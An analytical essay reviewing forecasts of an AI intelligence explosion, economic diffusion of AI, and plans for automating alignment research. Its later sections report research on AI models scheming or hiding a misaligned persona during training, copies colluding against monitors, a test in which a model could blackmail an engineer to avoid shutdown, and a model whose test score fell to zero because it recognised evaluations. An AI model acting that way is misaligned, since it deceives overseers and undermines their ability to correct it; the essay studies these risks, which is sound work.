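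### When the loop stops getting shorter

Ord concentrates on that delay, the time each trip around the loop takes, which he calls the generation time. He proves that capability can become infinite by a fixed date only if the generation times shrink towards zero fast enough to have a finite sum. Generation times of a half, a quarter, an eighth of a year and so on add up to one year. Times of a half, a third, a quarter of a year and so on also shrink towards zero, but their sum grows without limit. If there is any minimum generation time, only a limited number of generations fit before a given date, and their finite improvements can't add up to infinity.

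This changes the r = 2 case less than one might expect. The first six doublings take just under 18 months and make software 64 times as good as at the start, and the seventh would take about three weeks. If each doubling requires a new generation of model and no generation takes less than a month, the runaway never happens, but software still improves about 4,000-fold a year until it reaches some other limit.

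Ord thinks it plausible that growth would accelerate while automation shortened the research loop, continue at a steady machine pace once the loop could get no shorter, and level off as the systems approached a ceiling. He doubts that anyone in the field expects infinite capability. He also warns that even a constant tenfold speed-up would be dangerous, because it would fit a decade of progress into each year.

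Aschenbrenner also predicts a decade of progress in a year, so his argument doesn't need a mathematical singularity. Mowshowitz thought this schedule looked, if anything, strangely slow once AI could do the research. The simple model gives Mowshowitz some support, because a constant tenfold speed-up leaves out whatever the improved researchers add. But this holds only if r is above 1 and nothing else limits the researchers.

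### Diminishing returns and bottlenecks

The philosopher David Thorstad disputes the growth assumptions in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2025), which Rendall and colleagues count among the strongest sceptical cases. He argues that good ideas become harder to find, that a shortage of one input can hold back a whole process, and that physical limits eventually stop growth. He adds that huge increases in computing power have often produced only modest gains in performance.

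Diminishing returns do not settle the matter by themselves, because the simple model already allows for them. Ord shows how in a standard economic model of research, in which the rate of improvement is proportional to

L^λ × A^(1−β).

Here L is the number of researchers and A is the level of technology. The exponent λ is 1 if doubling the researchers doubles their output, and lower if they duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. With a fixed number of human researchers, any β above zero makes growth slower than exponential. When the researchers are AI systems, L rises in proportion to A, and growth explodes if λ is greater than β. The simple model sets λ to 1, so r equals 1/β. Thorstad's argument works only if ideas become harder to find faster than AI can add researchers. That may be true, but it doesn't follow from the general observation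 that research gets harder.

His point about modest gains also depends on the choice of scale, as trends in AI benchmarks do. Ord notes that chess programs have improved roughly in a straight line on the Elo scale used to rate players, but exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent.

The bottlenecks are harder to dismiss. If AI speeds up a share p of the work by a factor s and leaves the rest alone, the whole job goes

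1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s)

times as fast. When p is a half, even infinitely fast AI only doubles the pace. A tenfold speed-up requires AI to take over at least nine-tenths of what used to fill researchers' time, including the time they spent waiting for experiments to finish. The essay *My picture of the present in AI* does a similar calculation for the labs. It estimates that a 1.6-fold speed-up in engineering makes AI progress as a whole only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast, because engineering is only part of the labour, research also needs computing power for experiments, and some progress comes from larger training runs and more data.

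Researchers can partly get around a bottleneck by changing what they work on. When code becomes easy to produce, they can choose projects that need more code and less of whatever is still scarce. Kwa (2026) argued from Anthropic's figures that this was happening. In the second quarter of 2026, the company's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, though some of his colleagues at METR disagreed.

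A reply to Kwa's note points out that if coding once took half of a researcher's time, and every project still needed the same mix of coding and other work, code output could at most double unless people wrote code they had no use for. The eightfold figure therefore implies that either researchers changed the mix or much of the extra code was worth less. Kwa assumed the code had the same quality and verbosity as before, which is a large assumption about AI-written code.

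### Better choice of experiments

Making code easier to produce does not help a lab that has no spare chips for experiments. The lab might still get more from its chips by running better experiments, which depends on what researchers call taste, their judgement about which problems and experiments are worth the effort.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured part of this ability with eight new AI research tasks, such as choosing training data or making a model resist manipulation. The model being tested designed the experiments and interpreted the results, but had to leave writing and running code to a separate AI agent, which the human experts also used. Each attempt was limited to 40 hours on a single AI chip and one experiment at a time.

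The 24 experts recruited had experience at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two experts tried each task, and the best expert attempt served as the baseline. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as this baseline (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's.

The result weakens the objection that research must wait for experiments. An AI that can learn as much from half as many experiments, run one after another, finishes sooner. A larger cluster could not save this time, because it allows more experiments in each round but does not shorten the rounds. Efficiency has also doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

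Yet the models' final scores, relative to the experts', doubled at a steady rate of every 14.6 months. Both trends can occur together because scores usually rise little in the last hours of an attempt, so a model with slightly better results can reach an expert's final score many hours sooner. If this explains the difference, the three-month figure exaggerates how quickly models are becoming better researchers.

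The tasks were also easier than a lab's real problems because they came with a quick and reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, two models became roughly half as efficient, though with so few tasks the drop could have been due to chance. The models were worse than the experts at telling a real improvement from random variation, and the benchmark does not test whether they can pick a problem worth solving.

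Jaffe and Sherburn had another model classify 540 of the models' final submissions and about 1,600 experiments from the most successful attempts. It found no major component that was new to the literature. The experts invented nothing new either, so the models were not behind them in this respect. But an intelligence explosion would have to continue after researchers had used up the obvious combinations of known methods, and the benchmark provides no evidence that models can make progress beyond that point.

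Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. This raised the estimated chance of a runaway driven by research taste alone from 51% to 88% and moved the median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that taste improves as fast in a lab's largest experiments as on one chip.

### The speed-up at Anthropic

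The best outside evidence on whether the feedback loop has started is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, reviewed internal data and held about fifteen interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 times or 3 times.

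Their main public measurement, an index that combines many benchmarks, showed scores rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other methods of analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including every developer's models gave 1.4. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR cautioned that the index favours tasks with easily checked answers and that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow.

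METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, which makes the chip-buying loop an unlikely explanation. It guessed that AI's help with the research accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. That guess is very uncertain, and METR thought other causes had probably mattered a good deal in late 2025. Epoch AI had already attributed an earlier acceleration to reasoning models, so the effect of one important discovery can at first look like the start of an intelligence explosion.

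Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures in informal polls. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that those who used the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR gave these answers little weight. Even if they were right about the tasks people had in mind, the company as a whole might be moving only twice as fast as it would without AI. If AI made 55% of the work 12 times faster and left the rest unchanged, the overall pace would double. If it made that 55% instantaneous, the overall pace would still be only 2.2 times as fast.

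Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the removal made the work harder to check but said that revealing the causes of the speed-up would show others how to go faster. Readers therefore have to trust METR on the most important question here, which is whether bottlenecks lie ahead. METR saw no evidence of serious ones in the next 12 months, but its view had changed several times during the assessment and it was not confident.

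Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for a dramatic acceleration in AI progress, which the company meets if it either observes or expects one. According to Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the assessment showed that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic said in an amended securities filing on 10 November that it had met it. The company said it based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

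The statement is therefore partly a forecast, though from the company with the best data. Anthropic's earlier public estimate was, if anything, too cautious. In August it said AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic called a factor above two plausible in the private version of the same document, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators.

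A doubled pace shows that AI can speed up AI research, but an explosion requires the pace to keep rising. METR compared two periods, so its result can't show whether r is above 1. If r were 0.5, automation could still give research a large initial boost, but progress would then slow as improvements became harder to find.

### From faster research to superintelligence

After METR's report, Mowshowitz wrote that a naive extrapolation put full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their successors without people, less than a year away. He also quoted Benjamin Todd's projection from Anthropic's data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and almost fully automates it by the end of that year. That timing would almost exactly match Aschenbrenner's schedule.

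Fully automated AI research would still not be superintelligence, and Ord doubts that greater efficiency alone would lead to it, because much recent progress has come from training models on tasks with answers that a computer can check. Automated researchers could make that training far more efficient without finding a way to teach a model good judgement about politics or strategy. They might also lack training data on much of what skilled people know. They would have to find new training methods to overcome these limits, and TasteVal does not show that they can.

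Rendall and colleagues report that in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, more than half saw at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI surpassing people at most tasks. Aschenbrenner allows less than five years.

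## How fast capable AI would change the economy and the state

Even if a lab built superintelligence within a few years, the rest of the economy might change slowly. A forecaster can therefore be right about capability, meaning what a model can do, and badly wrong about its effect on things like output, jobs or the running of a government office. The effect also depends on adoption, meaning who uses the model and for how much of their work.

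The best-known sceptical account of AI's impact, by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is built on this distinction. *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, cites a finding that 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024. Most used it rarely, so it took up 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours and raised labour productivity by an estimated 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. Both ends of that range imply a 25% productivity gain during each hour of use. If a better model had doubled that gain but people had used it no more often, productivity would have risen by at most 1.75 points.

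### From invention to effect

When Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a "normal" technology, they mean that it is a tool people can keep control of and that its largest effects will take decades. They do not mean that it is minor, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies. So many readers missed this point that Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) had to explain it again in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*.

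*AI as Normal Technology* divides the process into four stages, each with limits on its speed. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product. Diffusion is the wider spread of that use, which may require firms to reorganise and governments to change the law.

Invention slows when researchers crowd around popular ideas, as they did for decades while neglecting neural networks. This is the weakest of the limits, given METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed. But Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument about AI's impact would hold no matter how fast AI methods improved.

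Innovation is slow where mistakes can do serious harm. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, mastered chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop, in which better cars collect better data, but their development took more than two decades because developers could not let them learn by crashing. Organisations also leave much of what they know unwritten, so developers may have to repeat the learning process in each industry or even each firm.

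AI adoption is slowest where decisions have serious consequences. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 uses of machine learning to predict people's behavior, such as whether they will commit a crime, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques. There are good reasons for caution. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for it. The tool looked accurate in Epic's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

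Their main example of diffusion is the electric factory. Owners first replaced the steam engine with an electric one and gained little. The benefits took nearly 40 years to show up in productivity statistics, after owners had rearranged whole factories around the production line and changed how they hired and trained workers.

In a conference keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan used this history to argue against the idea of AI as a "drop-in" worker, a description Aschenbrenner uses. He said that reorganising work around AI would take decades and had not really begun even in software engineering, which adopted AI early.

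The comparison with electrification in the 1880s explains well why buying a technology does not immediately bring its benefits, but it is a poorer guide to how long the delay will last. An electric motor could not help anyone redesign a factory, whereas a capable AI could plan the new workflow, write the software and train the staff. It still could not pass a law or speed up a drug trial in which doctors must wait to see whether patients relapse. Better AI would therefore shorten some delays but not others, and the history of electrification does not show how many of each to expect.

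### Resilience and the state

Narayanan and Kapoor think the benefits and risks of AI both come mainly from its use, so they want governments to concentrate on defences where people use it. They call this resilience, a system's capacity to deal with harm. It includes early-warning systems, accident reporting, whistleblower protection and AI tools for people who defend computer networks. They argue these measures would help however AI develops. They also favour open models and competition among regulators, though they admit these could make a superintelligence harder to control. They say governments should be ready to change course.

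Narayanan and Kapoor oppose nonproliferation, which means keeping powerful AI in a few hands through licences, export controls or bans on publishing model weights. The knowledge needed to build such AI is already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper, so they expect these controls to become either useless or draconian. A country that relied on them would also be badly exposed if someone leaked the weights. Aschenbrenner, by contrast, wants the state to put the most capable systems inside one heavily guarded programme.

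The slow diffusion of AI does not by itself justify Kapoor and Narayanan's policy. The journalist Derek Thompson accepted their view of the labour market but thought AI dangerous enough to warrant extraordinary government controls. In their reply, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they acknowledged that attackers can do harm with AI without waiting for organisations to adopt it. Their case on misuse therefore depends on a separate claim, that defenders can gain at least as much from AI as attackers if governments invest in defence.

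They doubt that the US government is good at building resilience, which needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies. Decades of accumulating vetoes and procedures have made all three hard to get. An executive order restricting a few companies is much easier to issue. This is a weakness in their proposal, because a government too slow to use AI well may also be too slow to prepare for it.

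AI might make government faster, but in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi argue that even AGI does not promise a truly "post-human bureaucracy".

### The position in 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor restated their view with Rishi Bommasani in November 2026, when the three announced a new research organisation. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), they call advanced AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. They still expect the pace of its effects to depend more on human and organisational change than on capability.

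Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. Enthusiasts say superintelligence will soon cure nearly every disease, and sceptics reply that clinical trials take years however quickly AI finds new drugs. Kapoor and colleagues agree with the sceptics about the trials but object to ending the discussion there. They ask whether computer simulations could replace some of the testing, and how regulators would have to change. On this view, the speed of AI's effects is partly a political choice, so any forecast that they will take decades is less certain.

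The word "transformative" is less of a change than it seems, since the 2025 essay had already compared AI to electricity. Their treatment of automated research has changed more. In 2025 they wrote that AI's impact would be slow however fast methods improved. In the 2026 keynote, Narayanan said the framework was correct unless and until a discontinuity, such as AI improving itself, made future impacts very different from past ones. He added that no milestone in a lab would suddenly put everyone out of work. But Aschenbrenner's central claim is that such a discontinuity is coming, so the exception covers most of their disagreement with him.

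Kapoor and colleagues take the possibility of automated research seriously, but they see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks. When they had leading AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers. This result is better evidence against imminent automated research than the history of electricity is, but it applies only to the agents they tested. They plan to repeat the test as models improve.

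### What each side can concede

David Manheim, who researches catastrophic risks, thought Aschenbrenner underrated how slowly much of the economy would adopt AI. He expected waves of bankruptcies as faster competitors displaced slow firms. There would be some delay while assets changed hands, and power would be more concentrated afterwards. In places, this displacement could spread AI faster than the factory precedent suggests, because a new firm built around AI has no old workflow to reorganise.

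Mowshowitz replied that Aschenbrenner does not much care how quickly most businesses adapt, because if the labs use AI workers to improve AI, a grocery shop that refuses to cut its costs will barely delay superintelligence. He added tentatively that the labs' suppliers might have to use AI workers too. That qualification could matter a great deal if research needs more chips and power stations, because construction and permits face many of the delays that Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

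In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) separates three claims made by people who expect superintelligence soon: that AI will shortly automate AI research, that this will quickly produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence will transform the world very soon after it arrives. Someone could accept the first two and reject the third.

| Claim | Narayanan and Kapoor | Aschenbrenner |
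|---|---|---|
| Models will keep improving quickly | Can accept | Essential |
| AI will greatly speed up AI research | Can accept, if its results still reach the world through slow institutions | Essential |
| Most firms will take many years to reorganise around AI | Essential | Can accept |
| Output and employment will look ordinary in 2027 | Can accept | Can accept |
| A lab or a government could use superintelligence to gain enormous power before most firms adopt it | Cannot accept | Essential |

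The last row matters most. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that an attacker can skip the slow stages. A lab, or an army with a secret programme, might also skip many of them, and Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence from factories and hospitals does not rule this out. Aschenbrenner has to show that a small group could turn better software into military strength within a year or two, which would also involve factories.

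Slow adoption weakens his prediction that the US government will step in, because officials who judge AI by its effect on jobs and growth may see little to alarm them until very late.

In *The Three AI Pills*, Mowshowitz says that sincere disagreements about AI are usually about future capabilities. The dispute with Kapoor and colleagues only partly fits this pattern, because they also expect rapid improvement. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, another critique of the 2025 essay, barely disputes its economics. It grants that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about the 2035 labour market, but denies that this is the important question.

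### Use and effects in 2026

Every two weeks the US Census Bureau asks about 200,000 businesses whether they used AI in any business function in the previous two weeks. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* (2026) reports that the share saying yes rose from 17.3% in early November 2025 to 24.6% by early October 2026. Goldman Sachs put it at 25% in December, according to IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs* (2026). If the share kept rising by about eight points a year, it would reach half in late 2029. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, calculated a recent average of 40.7% for firms with at least 250 employees, against 21% to 24% for those with fewer than 50.

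These numbers depend heavily on the question's wording. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked only about AI used in "producing goods or services", and in September 2025 about 12% of the largest firms said yes. By February 2026, under the broader wording, about 30% said yes. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* used the narrower question to estimate that 11% of Americans, weighted by employment, were using AI at work, and called demand "surprisingly flimsy". In October 2026 the Bureau replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" to comply with an executive order, a change that may affect later answers.

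Surveys of workers give higher figures because one employee in a firm can use AI when others do not. In February 2026, 50% of the 23,717 US employees Gallup surveyed said they used AI at work and 13% said they used it daily, according to TechRadar's *Is this the tipping point for AI at work?* (2026). Only about one in ten employees at organisations adopting AI strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done there. In November, Kemp's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) reported for Gallup that frequent users said they spent less time searching and writing, though most noticed no change in collaboration or mental effort.

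Effects on business results are smaller still. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69% of the firms used AI, nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the past three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or less than half a percent a year.

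AI may be starting to cause job losses. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 announced layoffs that employers attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted about 121,000 in the first ten months of 2026. If the two counts are comparable, more than half of the layoffs were announced in 2026. Employers may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, and neither count includes people firms never hired. An OECD survey found that employers using AI were more than three times as likely to have added staff as to have cut them, according to People Matters' *Goldman Sachs links 208,000 job cuts to AI since 2023* (2026).

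This evidence fits the claim that adoption is uneven and that effects come later still, though a rise of eight points a year is not very slow. It provides almost no information about automated research, because there are only a handful of frontier labs, and the Census figure would not noticeably change even if all of them handed all their research to AI. Aschenbrenner's forecast and the normal-technology view both allow for an ordinary-looking economy in 2026, so finding one gives little reason to prefer either.

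Adoption could still affect research, because customers help pay for the labs' chips. Mint cites an estimate by the bank JPMorgan Chase that technology companies would need about $650 billion a year in AI revenue to justify their planned spending to 2030, thirteen times what they were earning. Revenue would reach that level in about 15 months at the eightfold annual growth that Todd found among leading AI companies in 2026, or in a little over two years at the 3.2-fold growth of 2024. Growth that fast rarely lasts, and if it slowed, the labs would have to slow their spending on chips even if their models were still improving.

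## Whether alignment can be solved on a short schedule

An intelligence explosion would happen inside a few labs, so slow adoption in the wider economy would not give alignment researchers more time. Aschenbrenner believes researchers could keep control of AI systems even if the explosion took less than a year, provided they prepared well and used AI to help. His critics share his worry about the pace but doubt that anyone could solve alignment in so little time, or could tell whether they had.

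### Aschenbrenner's plan

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner expects the successors of today's training methods to keep working until AI systems reach roughly human level. Those methods depend on people being able to recognise bad behaviour. He imagines a model that learns to run a business by trial and error, with profit as its reward. Lying, fraud and hacking can make money, so training will reinforce them unless someone notices and penalises them. He therefore thinks of alignment as adding "side constraints" to whatever else a system is doing, such as not lying, not breaking the law and not copying itself out of the data centre.

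The first automated AI researchers will already be superhuman at some things, because a system that reaches human level at its weakest skill will have passed human level at others. Aschenbrenner compares supervising them to a bright high-school student supervising someone with a doctorate, and says that by the end of an intelligence explosion the supervisor is more like a first-grader. He wants people to solve the high-school version of the problem with several partial methods.

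One method is to have experts rate a model's work. Judging a paper takes hours while writing it takes months, so expert raters can catch some misbehaviour by models a little smarter than they are. AI assistants can help them catch more, for example by pointing out the one suspicious line in a million lines of code. Aschenbrenner is less hopeful that assistants would help with ideas the supervisor can't understand at all, for example if a model invented quantum physics and its supervisor knew only Newtonian physics.

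For problems people can't check, Aschenbrenner relies mostly on generalisation, in which a model applies what it learned from problems they can check. For example, models that learn good behaviour from English examples tend to behave well in French too. He and colleagues at OpenAI tested a small version of the problem by having a weak model supervise the training of a stronger one. The stronger model outperformed its supervisor but didn't reach its own full ability. He would also look for signs of lying in a model's internal activity and read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers.

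Once researchers trusted these somewhat superhuman systems, millions of copies would work on aligning their successors. Aschenbrenner wants extremely high confidence in the methods before each further order of magnitude. This standard is demanding because the risks add up. If each of ten handovers to a new generation independently had a 95% chance of going well, all ten would go well only about 60% of the time. At 99% each, the figure would be about 90%.

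He admits that a lab could not be sure its AI researchers were honest about their results. Alignment might also be harder to automate than other AI research because it has fewer trusted measures of success. He calls this approach of muddling through "in some sense a terrible plan". He wants further defences in case it fails, including computing clusters disconnected from the internet and AI monitors that might need as much computing power as the systems they watch.

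### Bensinger's objections

Rob Bensinger agrees with Aschenbrenner that superintelligence could be 5 to 15 years away and that the labs do not take the danger seriously enough. But he considers controllable superintelligence far more speculative than superintelligence itself, so he wants governments to halt development. He argues that Aschenbrenner's plan needs major scientific breakthroughs within months, including solutions to problems nobody has discovered yet, and that progress in the field has been slow.

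The evidence that alignment research has been slow is weak. In the 2021 contest where forecasters badly underestimated AI's progress in mathematics, they overestimated progress on only one of the four tests. That test measured how accurately image-recognition models classify pictures altered to fool them, and the best score was 66.6% against a forecast of 70.4%. The difference was small, and the test is only loosely related to alignment. Aschenbrenner could also answer that the field had perhaps a few dozen serious researchers in 2024, and that the point of his plan is to add millions of automated ones.

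Bensinger's other objection is that those automated researchers must be limited enough to be safe and honest, yet capable enough to solve problems that people have failed to solve. He thinks few systems, and perhaps none, meet both conditions. A lab would also have to work out, perhaps within weeks, whether each new system was telling the truth and whether its solutions were correct.

Nobody has measured where either limit lies. AI's uneven abilities leave some room for hope, because a model might become excellent at mathematics and experiments well before it could plan a long deception. But the ability to deceive could also come first, and a lab counting on the favourable order would need a way to check which ability its model had developed first.

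### Mowshowitz's objections

Zvi Mowshowitz rejects the idea that alignment is an ordinary engineering problem, in which a lab lists the ways a system could misbehave and adds a constraint against each. He does not expect such constraints to hold for a superintelligence. Whoever writes a rule has to foresee what it must prevent. A rule against lying, for example, does not stop a system from misleading people with carefully chosen true statements.

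He also doubts that checking research is much easier than doing it. Aschenbrenner concedes in his own example that catching fraud in a paper may take longer than the couple of hours he needs to judge its quality. An argument about how a superintelligence will behave is even harder to check, because a subtle error may not show up until someone builds the system.

Using many AI monitors may provide less protection than expected. Mowshowitz raises the possibility that superintelligences will adopt functional decision theory, under which an agent chooses as if its decision also determined what every similar reasoner will do. Copies of a system could then coordinate without communicating, and a copy assigned to monitor the others might join them. Aschenbrenner also suggests using weaker but more trusted models as monitors. This makes collusion less likely, but a weaker monitor may not understand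 what it is watching.

Mowshowitz argues that even if a system did everything its users asked, people under pressure to compete could hand it one decision after another until they no longer controlled the outcome.

In 2024 he put the chance of solving alignment at about 40% in favourable conditions and perhaps 10% with little time. If a government project had an even chance of securing the favourable conditions, the overall chance would be 25%. The 40% and 10% figures were his own rough guesses, and he made them before any of the experiments described below.

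### A persona that hides

Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, worried that a misaligned persona could hide during training. A language model learns to imitate many kinds of character from human writing, and later training strengthens one of them, the helpful assistant. But if the model can also take on a character that has other goals and understands that it is in training, that character could give the answers the trainers want. The trainers would then reward those answers without knowing which character produced them.

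This objection would undermine Aschenbrenner's plan at the point where people first hand work to AI. According to the talk *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, all the labs plan in some form to give much of their alignment work to automated researchers. Scheming, or pretending to be aligned while pursuing something else, is hard to remove by training because a scheming model and an honest one can behave identically. Further good behaviour in tests would therefore be weak evidence that a model was safe to put in charge of the next one.

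### The case for gradual progress

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the strongest reply to these doubts in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*. He agrees that evaluating the work is a central difficulty but points out that some alignment research is much easier to evaluate, because people can check it with experiments or formal methods such as mathematical proof. He proposes having AI do a huge amount of this research first, then using the results to help automate conceptual research, where experiments and proofs are less useful. He thinks this has a real chance of working.

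If an automated researcher invents a way to detect hidden flaws in models, people can test it by planting a flaw in a model and seeing whether the method finds it. They don't have to trust the researcher or follow its reasoning, so even one with bad intentions would have trouble passing off a useless method. This answers much of Bensinger and Mowshowitz's objection about checking, at least for this kind of work. But planted flaws may be easier to find than those that arise on their own, and the plan must still eventually address questions that no experiment can settle in advance.

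Anthropic has begun to automate work of this kind. It first had Claude look for better ways to use weak models as teachers for stronger ones, much the same problem that Aschenbrenner had studied at OpenAI. In a later project, Claude worked without human help, training models to do better on public benchmarks that test for failures such as deception and flattery. The company says that measuring success in alignment research is extremely difficult. A benchmark gives an automated researcher a clear target, but a model can score better on it without becoming more trustworthy in other situations.

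A reader of Carlsmith's essay raised the concern that alignment ultimately depends on fallible human judgement and that a sufficiently bad failure would leave nobody able to try again, a problem that careful work might never remove. Labs can, by contrast, ultimately judge research on AI capabilities by hard measures such as revenue, and can try again after a failure.

If human checking makes up a fifth of alignment work and AI can't take it over, the bottleneck formula for automated research implies that even infinitely fast AI would make the work only five times faster. If capabilities research runs ten times faster, as Aschenbrenner expects, each year would bring ten years of progress in capabilities but at most five in alignment.

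Current models also seem weaker at safety research than at many other tasks, as METR's attempt to have them design tests suggested. Mowshowitz's *AI #194* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks. This weakness may not last, but the plan needs automated alignment research to keep up from the start.

### Does good behaviour carry over?

Generalisation is the part of Aschenbrenner's plan that researchers can most easily test now, and *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, May 2026) reported encouraging results. The researchers gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of extra training, then measured how often it did wrong in fictional dilemmas designed to tempt it. In one, it had the means to blackmail an engineer who was about to shut it down.

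| Extra training | Share of tests in which the model misbehaved |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also reasons about its values | 3% |
| Nearly three times as much of that material | 1% |
| Advice to people who face ethical dilemmas themselves, using one twenty-eighth as much text | 1% |

The last row matters most because the training looked quite unlike the test. In the advice examples, a person faces the dilemma and the AI only talks to them. Training on these examples also gave the best overall result on a broader automated audit, whereas training on close copies of the test had improved the test score without reducing misbehaviour in areas the training had not covered.

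The reasons in the examples seem to have mattered more than the actions. Claude had rewritten each piece of advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave and why. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped this rewriting, the model misbehaved in 19% of tests. In a separate experiment, they trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs, and its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. Such gains lasted through later reinforcement learning.

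These results support Aschenbrenner's hope that a model can learn a principle in one setting and apply it in another. But people already knew that blackmail was wrong and could see whether the model had done it. With a superintelligence, good behaviour would have to carry over to cases where people could not recognise a failure. Kutasov and colleagues call aligning superintelligence an unsolved problem, and add that their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

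In December, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic was less hopeful. He wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the May results, because Kutasov and colleagues also found that some training barely carried over. They found training that carried over better by trying many variants, and they do not fully understand why it works. Researchers can rely on trial and error when they have months for each model and failures do little harm. During an intelligence explosion, they would need to predict which training would carry over before they built the next system. Lindsey was describing present models, so his finding does not show that such predictions are impossible.

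A good test score can mislead, as it did with Claude Sonnet 4.5. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that when Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on the model, the measured rate of misbehaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. During the audit before its release, Lindsey's team had to adjust the model's internal activity to make it less aware of being tested. Kutasov and colleagues later explained that Sonnet 4.5 had trained on invented scenarios similar to the blackmail test. In situations unlike its training, it still misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

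### Models that think about their training

Ngo's hidden persona would have to recognise training and consider how it might change the model. Axel Højmark and Ezra Newman of the safety lab Apollo Research found reasoning of this kind in GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (2026), they report that the model occasionally reasoned that a bad action now could be reinforced and make similar actions more likely later. It did this without being prompted to, and the test environments did not mention training.

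GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted. The finding therefore shows that a current model has one of the abilities needed for deception during training, but gives no sign that it has a harmful goal to hide. Thinking about training also doesn't mean that a model can control what training does to it. However, a superintelligence might be much better at that, and might not write down its reasoning for anyone to find.

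Højmark and Newman's best guess is that the behaviour grew out of reinforcement learning, as the model learned to think about what would earn a reward. If they are right, this is concerning because labs may produce such reasoning by accident while trying to make models more capable.

Kutasov and colleagues also found signs that training does not fully replace a model's other characters. In one test, Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. After training on the constitution, models also gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe, and this difference persisted even in Opus 4.5. These results suggest that the character labs train is only part of what a model can act out, which is where Ngo's objection starts. They do not reveal a second character with secret plans.

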